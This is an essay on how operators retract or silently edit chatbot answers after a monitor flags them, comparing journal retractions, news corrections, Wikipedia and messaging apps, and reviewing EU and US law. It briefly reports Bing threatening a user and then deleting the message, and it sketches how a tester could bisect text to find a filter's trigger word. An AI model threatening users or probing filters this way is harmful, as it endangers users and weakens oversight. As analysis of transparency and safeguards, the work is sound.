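Asking the chatbot for an explanation often makes things worse. Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reported on Reddit that when they asked about a block, the reasons the tools gave made no sense. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model inventing an answer. The model can only guess why something was blocked unless the operator passes on the monitor's verdict, for example in a note in its context.

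Research on explained removals began with social media. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), for example, studied how Reddit users behaved after being told why their posts were removed. A Reddit user wrote the removed post and can use the explanation to write the next one differently. But a chatbot's user wrote only the question, which may have been harmless, like the parent's question about a fever, so telling them to follow the rules would be useless and perhaps insulting. This user needs to know what was wrong with the answer and what to do now.

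The replacement text matters too. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study of refusals, found that people preferred an answer with some general information on the topic to an outright refusal, even when it included no details they could act on. Those participants hadn't seen a fuller answer first, and a user who has just watched one disappear might be harder to please. But a replacement that still explains how fever medicines work would tell that user more than "Let's talk about something else".

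## How publishers and messaging apps mark changed or deleted text

Journals, newspapers, Wikipedia and messaging apps also change or remove text after people have read it. Some keep the original visible beside a notice, some hide it from most people, and some remove it without leaving any sign that it existed.

### What a journal leaves in view

When a scientific journal retracts a paper, it normally keeps the paper online and marks it as unreliable. Doing the same with a chatbot's answer would count as labeling it, since the text stays in place.

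The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, updated its *Retraction guidelines* in September 2025. Under the guidelines, retractions are meant to correct the literature, not to punish the authors. The publisher can help investigate, but the editor makes the final decision unless the editor has a conflict of interest. COPE separates the two roles to limit the influence of business interests. Chatbot operators usually have no such separation, because the company that decides whether an answer was wrong would also be embarrassed by admitting it.

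The retraction notice is a publication in its own right. CONCYTEC's *Correcciones post-publicación y retracciones*, a set of training slides from Peru's science council, lists what COPE expects of it. The notice should name the paper and its authors, link to the paper, explain the reasons and be free to read. The paper stays available under a transparent watermark. The notice can also name an outsider who raised the concerns, with that person's permission, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. (Retraction Watch is a news site that tracks withdrawn research.)

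COPE also advises editors on retracting many papers at once, which journals sometimes do after discovering organized fraud. Some authors may have had no part in the fraud, so COPE says editors should offer to have their papers reviewed again before the retraction notices appear. When a monitor erases a chatbot's answer within seconds, nobody has a comparable chance to object.

COPE sets no deadline for publishing the notice, but says editors should do so as soon as they are confident that the paper is unreliable, without waiting for uncooperative authors or a university's investigation. Andrew Grey, a University of Auckland researcher who has identified many problematic papers, told Retraction Watch that this was too vague. He said notices should appear within a few weeks of the decision but can take many months.

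If an investigation will take a long time, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers about a possible problem before anyone has confirmed it. A chatbot's equivalent might be a label reading "We are checking the dose in this answer." Such a label would suit a monitor that raises many false alarms, because if a reviewer clears the answer, the operator can remove the label and the user still has the original text.

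The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, deals with how to spread the news. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024) recommends that publishers:

- put "RETRACTED:" before the title, with the colon, so that nobody confuses a retracted paper with one about "Retracted Teeth"
- add a watermark, and print the retraction date on the first page and in a running header
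- include the word "RETRACTED:" in any citation that a reader downloads
- link the paper to the notice and the notice to the paper
- tell the databases and archives that received the paper, and where feasible the people responsible for work that relies heavily on it.

These steps are meant to reach people who never visit the journal's website, such as a researcher who opens the PDF from a search engine. A label on a chatbot's answer would also need to reach people who read the answer outside the chat. If the parent in the medicine example copied the dose after the operator had labeled it, the client program could add the warning to the copied text.

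NISO recommends giving a reason but does not treat it as essential, because the law sometimes limits what a publisher can disclose about misconduct. Both organizations' rules are voluntary, and journals don't always follow them. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch that some notices say only that the paper has been retracted.

### When a journal removes the text

NISO reserves full removal for rare cases, such as a court order, a risk to someone's privacy or legal rights, a risk to public or environmental health, or text that the journal published without the necessary license.

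Even when a publisher removes a retracted paper, its title, authors and other details stay online on a "tombstone" page. The notice should explain the removal as well as the retraction, because the reasons can differ. A journal might retract a paper because it had already appeared elsewhere, and remove it because publishing it again breached a copyright license.

A chatbot operator can usually leave a wrong answer in view with a correction, but must remove instructions for making a weapon. A wrong dose falls between these cases, because a hurried parent might read the number and miss the warning above it. The operator could replace the dose with a notice, or tombstone: "We removed a dose of 10 milliliters from this answer because it was wrong. The right dose is 5 milliliters." The parent could still compare the old number with the grandmother's message, but could no longer mistake it for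 advice.

### How often retracted papers still pass as valid

Even a carefully marked retraction does not reach everyone who uses the paper. In *Continued use of retracted papers*, Hsiao and Schneider (2022) collected 13,252 passages, most of them single sentences, that cited a retracted biomedical paper. They counted citations starting the year after retraction, to allow for articles that were already on their way to publication. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction.

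A citation that doesn't mention the retraction might still criticize the paper, so this figure doesn't show how many authors relied on it. Bar-Ilan and Halevi (2017), in *Post retraction citations in context*, get closer to measuring this by judging the tone of 238 documents that cited retracted articles. The vast majority were positive, even though the publisher's site displayed a clear notice. Some of the articles they praised contained made-up data. The sample included only articles with more than 10 recent citations, so it is a poor guide to retracted papers in general. Among the earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider review, the share of positive citations ranges from 30% for one Covid-19 paper to 91% for a group of psychology papers.

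Retraction does reduce how much people use a paper. In one of those earlier studies, citations fell after retraction for 96% of 250 articles. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of retracted papers and found that 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, but the typical number was only one. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, however, reports that about 30% of the cited articles in its review had more citations after retraction than before. Timing probably explains part of this, because a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations.

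People are more likely to know about a retraction if it made the news. In 2010, The Lancet fully retracted a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield and others that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The paper had 644 citations before the retraction and 1,115 after, according to a table reproduced by CONCYTEC, but Hsiao and Schneider report that 72% of the citations from 2011 to 2018 mentioned the retraction. A chatbot's mistake almost never gets this kind of publicity.

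Errors also spread through people who never saw the original. Hsiao and Schneider describe a study of one retracted paper that traced 161 citations to articles that had used it. Twenty-three of those citations relied on the retracted paper's information without citing the paper. The grandmother is in a similar position, because she got the dose from the parent and may not know it came from a chatbot.

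Some scientists may keep reasoning from a finding they know was retracted, which would be the continued influence effect. But the low rate of acknowledgment suggests that many never learned of the retraction, perhaps because they used an old PDF or copied the reference from another paper.

Markers help language models too. Gracia showed five models 59 pairs of passages from EU laws, each with the original wording and the official correction, and asked which applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. When each passage had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the figure rose to 93%, and the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labeled test was easy because the labels nearly gave the answer, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. Still, the result suggests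 that an operator who leaves both doses in a chatbot's history should say which one is the correction and when it was made.

### Three withdrawn AI manuscripts

OpenAI has applied something close to a journal's rules to text written by AI. On October 6, 2026, it published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, covering 372 math problems. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

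Each withdrawn manuscript now has a notice explaining the gap in the proof, according to Retraction Watch's roundup *‘Give this paper a good review’*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, for example by repairing proofs and stating assumptions more clearly. Alex Townsend, a Cornell mathematician, was not surprised that one error had affected three manuscripts and suspected that people would find more.

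OpenAI could trace the damage because each manuscript had a title and a public address, and it was clear which ones depended on the faulty construction. If a chatbot writes the same faulty proof for one student, that proof has no public address, and the student may have based a week's homework on it without anyone else knowing.

### Correction notes and stealth edits in newspapers

News websites rewrite articles all day as events develop, so they can't attach a notice to every change. The New York Times commits to correcting all factual errors, large and small. Online, it fixes the article and adds a note identifying the mistake, often beginning "An earlier version of this article misstated". It generally leaves no note when it is only adding new developments or improving the writing.

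That policy doesn't cover edits that change what an article implies without fixing a factual error. In March 2016, while Bernie Sanders was running for the Democratic presidential nomination, the Times published an article about his record in Congress. The first headline credited him with scoring victories for years "via legislative side doors." Within hours, editors had described the victories as "modest" and added a passage doubting that his approach could work for a president. The article had no note about these changes.

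Readers accused the paper of stealth editing, or changing an article without notice. Editors told Margaret Sullivan, then the paper's public editor (an in-house critic who took up readers' complaints), that they had wanted to add context. Sullivan concluded that the changes were large enough that the paper should have told readers about them. Someone who read the article in the morning would have come away with a different impression from someone who read it that evening.

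The Sanders campaign had already shared the first version on social media, so its link now led supporters to a less flattering article that the campaign appeared to recommend. A chatbot user could have the same problem after sending a colleague a link to a conversation that the operator later edits.

The critics could prove their case because NewsDiffs, an independent website, had been saving successive versions of Times articles and showing the differences between them. Nobody outside a chatbot's company keeps such a record of private conversations with the chatbot.

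The dispute also shows that a rule covering only factual errors is too narrow. An operator might add "only for children over 30 kilograms" to an answer that gave a dose. The earlier version may have contained no factual errors, but a parent whose child weighs 15 kilograms would urgently need to know about the change.

### Graded access on Wikipedia

Wikipedia lets almost anyone change an article, but it keeps the old versions. Every saved edit appears in a public history with its time and the account that made it, and readers can compare any two versions. The article itself doesn't mark ordinary edits, so readers have to check the history to see what changed.

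Some text is too harmful to leave in a page's history. On the English Wikipedia, administrators, who are experienced volunteers chosen by other editors, can use revision deletion to hide the text of a particular version. They can do this for serious copyright violations and grossly offensive material, among other things, but not for ordinary rudeness. Suppression is stricter and mainly covers private personal information and possible libel. It hides the text from administrators as well, so only a small group called oversighters can see it.

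| Action | Who can still read the original text | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Everyone | Both versions |
| Revision deletion | Administrators | A crossed-out entry in the history, and an entry in a public log |
| Suppression | Oversighters | A crossed-out entry in the history, but no public log entry |

An operator could copy this arrangement by letting users reopen answers that were merely wrong, while letting only trained safety staff read those with weapon instructions. Support staff could confirm that an answer had been removed without being able to read it. Wikipedia's administrators can also check one another's revision deletions because they can all still read the text. An operator would lack this check if only the team that deleted an answer could read the remaining copy.

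Wikipedia also has a custom for its discussion pages that suits conversations well. Editors can fix a comment that nobody has answered, but once somebody has replied, they should cross out the old words and mark the new ones, because a silent change could make the reply look foolish. In the medicine example, the parent replies with a question about four doses. If the operator silently changed the 10 to a 5, a parent who had multiplied the old dose by four would seem to have made an arithmetic mistake.

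### What messaging apps show

In a messaging app, the person who deletes a message is usually the person who wrote it. The table lists the rules of four large apps as of 2025, though the companies change them often.

| App | Time limit for deleting a message for everyone | What the recipient sees afterward | Time limit for editing | Can the recipient read the earlier version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
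| WhatsApp | About two and a half days | "This message was deleted" | 15 minutes | No, there is only an "edited" label |
| Signal | 24 hours | A notice that the sender deleted a message | 24 hours, up to 10 edits | Yes |
| Telegram (private chats) | None | Nothing | 48 hours | No, there is only an "edited" label |
| iMessage | 2 minutes | A notice that the sender unsent a message | 15 minutes, up to 5 edits | Yes |

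Telegram's rule is the most permissive of the four. Either person in a private chat can delete any message from both phones, including messages the other person wrote, and the app leaves no marker. A Telegram deletion is therefore the most similar to a silent edit by a chatbot's operator.

Apple tightened its rules for unsending and editing messages before releasing them. In a test version of its iPhone software in the summer of 2022, people had 15 minutes to unsend a message, and recipients could not see the original text of an edited message. Michelle Simpson Tuegel, a lawyer who represents survivors of abuse, wrote to the company that an abuser could send a threat and then erase the evidence. A later test version cut the limit to two minutes and let recipients read earlier versions of an edited message. It isn't clear how much the letter influenced these changes. The same concern applies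 to chatbots, since Bing threatened Seth Lazar in a message that then disappeared.

The parent who passed on the wrong dose could no longer edit or unsend the text on iMessage after an hour. On WhatsApp, the parent could still delete it, but the grandmother would then see only that a message had been deleted. On Signal, the parent could change the 10 to a 5, and the grandmother could look up the earlier number if she noticed the edit label. The safest choice in any of the apps is to send a new message saying "The dose I sent was wrong. It's 5, not 10," because a new message triggers a notification and an edit may not.

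In a WhatsApp group, an administrator can delete anyone's message, and the placeholder then shows that an administrator deleted it. Administrators of large Telegram groups have a list of recent actions, where they can read messages that others have edited or deleted for about two days afterward. Ordinary members can't see this list.

### Why deletion is only a request

WhatsApp warns users that recipients may see a message before it is deleted or if the deletion fails, and that the sender won't find out if it fails. The reason is clearest in XMPP and Matrix, two open messaging standards. Anyone can write a client for them or run a server, so a conversation may be stored on equipment belonging to many people.

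XMPP handles changes through optional extensions:

1. Last Message Correction lets a sender replace their latest message. The sender's program sends the full corrected text, along with the identifier of the message to replace. A recipient's program that supports the extension swaps the texts and should show that the message has changed.
2. Message Retraction sends the identifier with a request to delete. A server that keeps an archive can replace the old text with a tombstone, which records that a message was there.
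3. Moderated Message Retraction is for group chats. A moderator asks the group's server to retract someone else's message, and the server tells everyone's program to remove it. The instruction can name the moderator and give a reason.

XMPP's designers also planned for programs that don't support these extensions. An older program displays a correction as an ordinary new message, so it appears after the original instead of replacing it. A retraction leaves the original in place too, but it can include a fallback sentence saying that the sender tried to retract an earlier message and that the recipient's program doesn't support this.

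Chatbot operators could borrow the fallback of also sending a plain sentence as ordinary text. A client program that didn't recognize an instruction such as Dify's `message_replace` would still display the sentence.

Matrix calls deleting a message "redaction". Each server in a conversation keeps its own copy, and each message refers to earlier ones by a hash, so removing a message completely would leave later messages pointing to something that no longer exists. To redact a message, the sender or a moderator sends a new item that names the old one. Each server that complies then removes the text but keeps some fields, including who sent the message and when. The hash is computed only from the fields that are kept, so references to the message remain valid.

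Even when a Matrix server applies a redaction, it may not erase the text immediately. Synapse, a widely used Matrix server, keeps the original in its database for seven days by default.

Neither standard can force anyone to delete a message. The recipient's phone may be switched off when the request arrives. Their app may ignore deletion requests or have been modified to save deleted messages, and the owner of another server can keep whatever it has received. Encryption doesn't solve this, because the recipient's device has to decrypt a message before anyone can read it. The sender also can't reliably check whether the message was deleted, because an app that kept the text could still report deleting it.

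A chatbot operator that runs both the server and the official app has much more control than the sender of an XMPP message, who can request an edit or retraction but can't force the recipient's app to apply it. The operator can make its own app apply the change, and it can delete the stored conversation. But when other companies build their own client programs on its model, its control is roughly as limited as the XMPP sender's.

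### How people interpret a deletion

People who see that something has been deleted tend to guess why. In *Empirical Understanding of Deletion Privacy*, Minaei, Mondal and Kate (2022) surveyed 191 people about deleting social media posts. More than 80% had deleted at least one. The main reason they gave was that the post was no longer relevant, but most believed that a deletion indicates the post contained something damaging to its owner.

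If a chatbot's answer carried a marker with no explanation, users would probably make similar guesses. After a false alarm, a user might conclude that the answer contained something shocking or that their own question was improper.

Yılmaz, Gasaway and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people for *Perceptions of Retrospective Edits, Changes, and Deletion on Social Media*. The participants thought that being able to fix past mistakes was crucial, but worried that people could deceive others by selectively changing or removing posts. They knew that a change could affect people who had already replied to a post or shared it. They thought markers and notifications could reduce the harm if they suited the situation.

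Both studies were about posts that people had written themselves or seen on social media, and neither tested whether a marker changes what readers believe. But they suggest that people accept later changes more readily when those affected can tell they were made.

### Why a chatbot's answer is a different case

Many people read a published article and can compare what they saw. Libraries and archives also hold copies that the publisher can't alter, so someone may well notice an unmarked change. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, and if that person didn't save it, only the operator that changed the answer has a copy of the original.

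Messaging apps give the sender more freedom to delete, partly because the words are the sender's own. People regret things they have said, and the recipient can still ask them what the message was. A chatbot that gives a parent the wrong dose has no comparable claim to privacy. The parent asked for the answer and may have acted on it, and if the operator has cleared the model's history, the chatbot can't explain what it said.

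Of these arrangements, an operator retracting a chatbot's answer is most similar to a moderator removing someone else's message from a group chat. In both cases, a third party removes text that two others have exchanged. But a moderator usually acts in front of the group's members, who can object, while the chatbot's operator acts alone. The operator also supplied the text it is removing, so a company worried about complaints has more reason to hide its mistake than a moderator has to hide a stranger's insult.

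If a chatbot has user accounts, its operator knows which account received a wrong answer, such as an incorrect dose, and when, so it can send a correction to that person alone. A journal can't tell who has downloaded a paper and has to hope that its notice reaches them.

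## Whether the user must be told

No EU or US law appears to expressly require an operator to tell the user when it changes its own chatbot's answer, but several general laws could apply in particular cases. Even where the law allows a silent edit, the operator may have a moral duty to tell the user.

### The EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties that cover chatbots, and most of them have applied since August 2, 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published amendments to the Act nine days earlier. The amendments postponed only some of the Article 50 duties, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026). The table applies each of the four duties in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) to a retracted answer.

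| Article 50 duty | Effect on a retracted answer |
|---|---|
| Design the system so that people know they are interacting with AI | None, because this doesn't cover changes to what the AI wrote |
| Put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or AI-altered content | Replacement text written by AI needs the same mark as the original |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by physical traits | None |
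| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-written text published to inform the public | None, because a private answer isn't published |

The marking duty comes closest to requiring that the user be told. The Commission counts any AI alteration of existing content as manipulation, even if an AI also wrote the original. If an AI system changed the dose in the medicine example from 10 milliliters to 5, the new text would therefore need a mark. But the mark identifies text as artificial, not as changed, and it is meant for software, so the parent would see no difference.

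The timing is wrong too, because users must get the information Article 50 requires by their first interaction or exposure, and a late flag comes afterward.

A lawyer could still appeal to the purpose of the rules. The Commission explains that telling people they are talking to an AI should help them avoid relying on it too much and adjust how far they trust it. A silent edit works against both aims. The Commission also expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, including health advice, and a disclosure whenever someone asks what the system is or seems confused about whether it is an AI. But these notices only tell people that they are dealing with an AI, so they wouldn't answer a user who asks about what the chatbot wrote, such as "Didn't you tell me 10?" The guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

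### The Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers removals by hosting services, which store information for their users. If a service removes a user's post because the post is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must send the user a statement of reasons by the date of the removal, provided it has an electronic address for the user. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the rule it was based on, whether the service used automated tools, and how the user can challenge the decision.

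A user whose answer has been deleted would want much the same information, but Article 17 covers only "information provided by the recipient of the service", meaning the user. The parent provided the question about the fever, and the model wrote the answer. So even if a chatbot counts as a hosting service, the operator might have to give the parent reasons for deleting the question but not for deleting the answer with the wrong dose.

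Article 17 might apply if the user has published the answer. Some chatbots let users share a conversation through a public link. A user who creates a link arguably provides the whole conversation, including the model's answers, for the operator to host. If the operator then took down the shared page, it could owe the user a statement of reasons.

### Consumer law

The Commission points out that the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies alongside Article 50. The directive prohibits misleading actions and omissions that are likely to change a consumer's "transactional decision", such as whether to buy a service, keep paying for it or use a right under the contract. Renewing a chatbot subscription or asking for a refund is a transactional decision, but giving a child medicine is not. A parent could argue that they would have canceled if they had known about the wrong dose.

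It wouldn't matter that only one customer was misled, because false information given to a single consumer can be a misleading practice. The Court of Justice held this in 2015 when it ruled against the Hungarian cable company UPC, which had given a subscriber the wrong end date for a billing period. The parent's case would be strongest if the operator's support staff relied on the edited transcript and insisted that the chatbot had said 5 milliliters all along.

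In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The commission treats half-truths as deceptive more readily than plain silence. A transcript that shows 5 milliliters at 2:15 p.m. implies that the chatbot stated that dose at 2:15, while a gap left by a retracted answer implies much less.

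The test for unfairness may fit the medicine case better. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A parent who doesn't know the dose was wrong can't avoid giving it again, and only the operator benefits from hiding the error. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let them sue. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these rules to a retracted chatbot answer.

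US product liability law also has a test for when a seller should warn people after a sale. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of that law, which many courts consult, sets four conditions:

- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people at risk and can assume they are unaware of it.
- A warning would reach them, and they could act on it.
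- The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

The wrong-dose case meets all four conditions if the parent has an account. But US courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's answer counts as a product, and not every state accepts a duty to warn after a sale.

### Companion chatbots and personal data

Laws in New York (effective November 2025) and California (effective January 2026) regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or romance. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose in many situations that the companion is not human. New York requires reminders at least every three hours during long conversations, and California requires the same for users the operator knows are minors. Neither law requires an operator to disclose that it has changed an earlier message. An operator whose procedure calls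 for showing a crisis line number could replace a harmful reply with that number without telling the user about the original.

The closest thing to an express duty to tell the user is in Article 19 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. When a company corrects or erases someone's personal data because the GDPR entitles them to this, it must inform everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

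Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a named neighbor has a criminal conviction, and the neighbor gets the operator to correct this. The user arguably counts as a recipient of the data under Article 19 of the GDPR, so the operator would have to tell them about the correction unless that was impossible or took disproportionate effort. If the operator can look up the user's account in its log, it would struggle to argue that sending a short message takes disproportionate effort. But Article 19 protects the person the data describes, so it gives a parent no general right to be told that the chatbot gave them a wrong dose.

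### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

Developers' documents set stricter standards of honesty than these laws, at least for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines lying to include "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". The model should also be open about its own actions, especially any that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. Changing a dose from 10 milliliters to 5 is both surprising and consequential. OpenAI uses incorrect medication doses as an example of the mistakes a model can make when it has understood the task.

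OpenAI has updated the Model Spec twice since then, most recently on August 18, 2026, when it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The summaries of both updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to the rule against lying.

That rule is a default that a business building on OpenAI's models can override with an explicit instruction. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a chatbot named Fred not to reveal which model it runs on, and Fred gives an evasive answer. A business could presumably also tell its chatbot not to discuss removed answers. But OpenAI warns that using a model's output to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

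Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) gives users some protections that a business deploying Claude cannot switch off. By default, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. It should never deceive them in ways that could cause real harm or that they would object to. Claude may withhold its reasons for declining, but it must be open about not helping. For a retracted answer, the equivalent would be a notice that the answer was removed, without a reason.

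In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's reason for holding Claude to a high standard of honesty: as AI systems become more capable and influential, "people need to be able to trust what AIs like Claude are telling us". A user can't rely on a chatbot's account of a conversation if the operator can secretly change it.

### Whether the model's rules bind the rest of the system

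OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the Model Spec describes "the model, not the entire product", and that monitoring and policy enforcement are separate layers. Read literally, the Spec's rule against lying doesn't apply to OpenAI's filters, including a monitor that erases an answer.

Some of OpenAI's promises do bind the company. It promises never to use system messages (instructions the company gives the model) in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. It also promises people transparency about the important rules and reasons behind its models' behavior. That second promise would support publishing a general policy on retractions, but it is harder to read as a promise to announce each one.

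This leaves a gap, because whether a model is lying depends on the information it has. If the operator has changed the 10 to a 5 in the conversation history, the model will tell the parent that it said 5. The statement is false, but the model isn't lying, since its history contains no other dose. The operator knows the truth but hasn't written to the parent. The parent has therefore been deceived without anyone breaking the rule.

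An operator who retracts an answer and leaves a clear marker can fairly argue that this isn't dishonest, because removing text is not a statement. That defense doesn't cover a replacement, because the parent will take the new text to be what the chatbot originally wrote. The reasons for making a model honest therefore apply to the operator's edits too, even if the documents don't. Otherwise, an operator could get around the model's honesty rules by moving the deception into a filter. Anthropic's apps already tell users when a flag has moved them to another model, which is more than its rules for Claude strictly require.

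### Reasons to tell the user

The most urgent reason to tell the user is that they may have acted on the text, as the parent did by messaging the grandmother. The user is best placed to prevent any resulting harm, but without a notice they won't know they need to.

Users also can't object to a removal they don't know about. In the earlier illustration of mistaken flags, only 16% of retractions removed harmful text, so most affected users would have had good grounds to complain. Their complaints would help the operator, which otherwise has little way of learning which flags were wrong.

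Finally, a silent edit can make people doubt their own memory. If the grandmother gives the child 10 milliliters and the family later tries to work out what went wrong, the parent will find a 5 on the screen. Even if the child is fine, the parent may feel guilty for years about the chatbot's mistake.

Evidence from news corrections suggests that notices can reduce trust, which might worry an operator. But users who trust a chatbot only because they haven't heard about its errors trust it too much.

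### When a notice could do harm

A notice that describes the removed content can repeat the harm. It can usually name only the category, as in "We removed instructions that may break our rules on dangerous chemicals." A wrong dose is an exception, because the parent needs the old number, which is harmless once the notice says it is wrong.

Another objection is that notices help people find a filter's limits. OpenAI's Model Spec warns that a determined person can learn a secret by asking many questions and watching which ones the model refuses. It therefore says the model should answer as if it didn't know when a refusal would itself reveal hazardous or confidential information. In one example, a user describes mixing three chemicals in a certain order, hoping for confirmation that they make a weapon, which a refusal would give.

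Silent edits offer little protection against people testing a filter, because they will be watching the screen or saving the output as it streams. Suppose a single word in a 1,000-word text triggers the filter. A tester could submit half the text, see whether it is removed, and keep halving the part that must contain the word, finding it in about ten attempts without any notice. A notice that quoted the offending sentence would save most of that work, but one that gives only a broad category adds little, since testers know what they asked about. Anthropic already names the policy area to developers when it blocks an answer. Limiting repeated attempts from one account would do more to stop testers than hiding removals from everyone.

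The chemical example does need careful wording. "We removed this because it explains how to make a weapon" would confirm that the recipe works. "This may break our rules" confirms much less and is more accurate, since many flags are false alarms.

A notice can also reveal private information about a third party. "We removed a detail about Anna's medical treatment" reveals that Anna is having treatment. The notice should refer only to "another person's private information", without naming the person or describing the information. If the user's question named Anna, the user can still infer that the answer contained something private about her, but a user who saw the answer already knows that.

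The last objection is that people stop reading notices if they get too many. The Commission calls this "banner blindness" and advises companies to fit their disclosures to the context. Retraction notices alone should be manageable. At the earlier illustration's rate of about 595 retractions per 100,000 answers, someone who gets 20 answers a day would see one roughly every eight days. But if the operator also announced spelling fixes, and made them in 5% of answers, that person would get about one more notice a day, and about eight out of nine notices would be trivial. The operator can avoid this by giving minor edits a small "edited" label that opens the earlier version, and saving prominent notices for changes that matter.

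### Four cases

The table lists suggestions for what an operator should do in four cases. These are ethical judgments, and in most places the law doesn't clearly require operators to follow them.

| What the operator changed | A sufficient notice | When | Contact a user who has left? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong medicine dose | "We told you 10 milliliters. That was wrong. The right dose is 5. If anyone has already given the higher dose, call a pharmacist or poison center now. Please tell anyone you sent it to." | As soon as the operator has confirmed the error, with a provisional warning before that | Yes, at once |
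| Instructions for making a weapon | "We removed part of this answer because it may break our rules on weapons. You can ask for a review." | When the text disappears | No |
| A third party's personal data | "We removed another person's private information. Please don't use or share it." | When the text disappears | Yes if the information was false and damaging, otherwise usually not |
| A spelling mistake | A small "edited" label | When the text changes | No |

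If a monitor flags a dose that a chatbot has given a parent, the operator should warn the parent without waiting for certainty. The flag may be a false alarm, though, and a hasty correction could replace a right dose with a wrong one. A notice such as "Don't use this dose until we have checked it" avoids both a late warning and a wrong correction, as long as a qualified person checks the dose quickly.

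If the parent has closed the app, the operator should send a phone notification or an email, and keep trying until the parent opens the correction. Other people may see the alert on a locked phone, so it could read "Safety correction to an answer you received today" and leave the name of the medicine for the app. An operator without contact details can only show the notice when the parent returns. If another company runs the app, the model's developer should alert that company, which may know how to reach the parent.

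**Dangerous instructions.** A message sent hours later could remind a malicious user to save a copy from elsewhere or suggest that the instructions were worth having. A marker in the conversation is enough for an innocent user, such as a chemistry student who wants the decision reviewed. If the user seems to be at risk of suicide, the notice should also say where to get immediate help.

The answer changes when the instructions endanger the person following them. If a chatbot recommends cleaning a bathroom with bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed, the operator should contact the user immediately, name the two products and explain the danger, as in the case of the wrong dose.

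**Personal data.** When an answer contains personal data, the operator also has to consider the person it describes. If the chatbot revealed a stranger's real home address, a follow-up message would mainly draw attention to it, and could increase the danger if the user wants to harm that person. The operator should consider warning the stranger instead. If the chatbot wrongly described the user's neighbor as a convicted criminal, the user may be repeating the claim to other people on the street, and only a correction can stop that. The correction has to name the neighbor and state that the claim was false. Article 19 of the GDPR could require this kind of message.

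Fixing a spelling mistake, such as changing "recieve" to "receive", doesn't affect anything the user might do, so a label is enough, and leaving it out would do little harm. But the size of an edit is a bad guide to its importance. Changing "mg" to "mcg" adds one letter and divides the dose by 1,000. A spelling corrector could easily confuse hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, a blood pressure drug. Any edit that changes a number, a unit, a name or a line of computer code should get the same review as a factual correction, even if the program that made it classed it as a typo.

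## How to keep a record of the original and of every change

Suppose the parent complains a month after the chatbot gave the wrong dose, and the screen now shows 5 milliliters. The operator can find out what happened only if its log still holds the original answer and every later change. Outsiders also need a reason to trust the log, because the operator wrote it and may be at fault.

Chat records are already used as evidence in court. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two lawsuits, against Character Technologies and OpenAI, in which the plaintiffs submitted full conversations to show that a chatbot had caused harm. According to the paper, the records' authenticity in such cases depends on seized devices, later admissions or an assumption that nobody has altered the company's logs.

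### What the log has to hold

The table lists what an investigator would need to reconstruct an edit, with made-up entries for the medicine example.

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| The original text, or a fingerprint of it | The full answer, with a dose of 10 milliliters |
| What the user's screen displayed, and when | 10 milliliters from 2:15:00 p.m., and 5 from 2:16:00, according to the client program |
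| The monitor, its version and its verdict | Dose checker 3.2, "too high for the child's weight", 2:15:30 |
| The action, and who approved it | Automatic rewrite of one passage, with no human approval |
| The replacement | The same passage with 5 milliliters |
| The notice | The exact wording, sent at 2:16 and opened at 2:40 |
| The model context before and after | The history with 10, then the history with 5 and a note about the change |

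Investigators need to know which version of the monitor flagged the original answer, because operators retrain their monitors and the current version may pass that answer.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log for AI agents with similar contents. For each step, the log records which monitors judged the action, their verdicts (allow, deny or escalate) and the version of the policy they applied. If a person approved the step, it also records who they were and what they saw at the time. It leaves out the model's private reasoning, partly because that reasoning can contain sensitive information.

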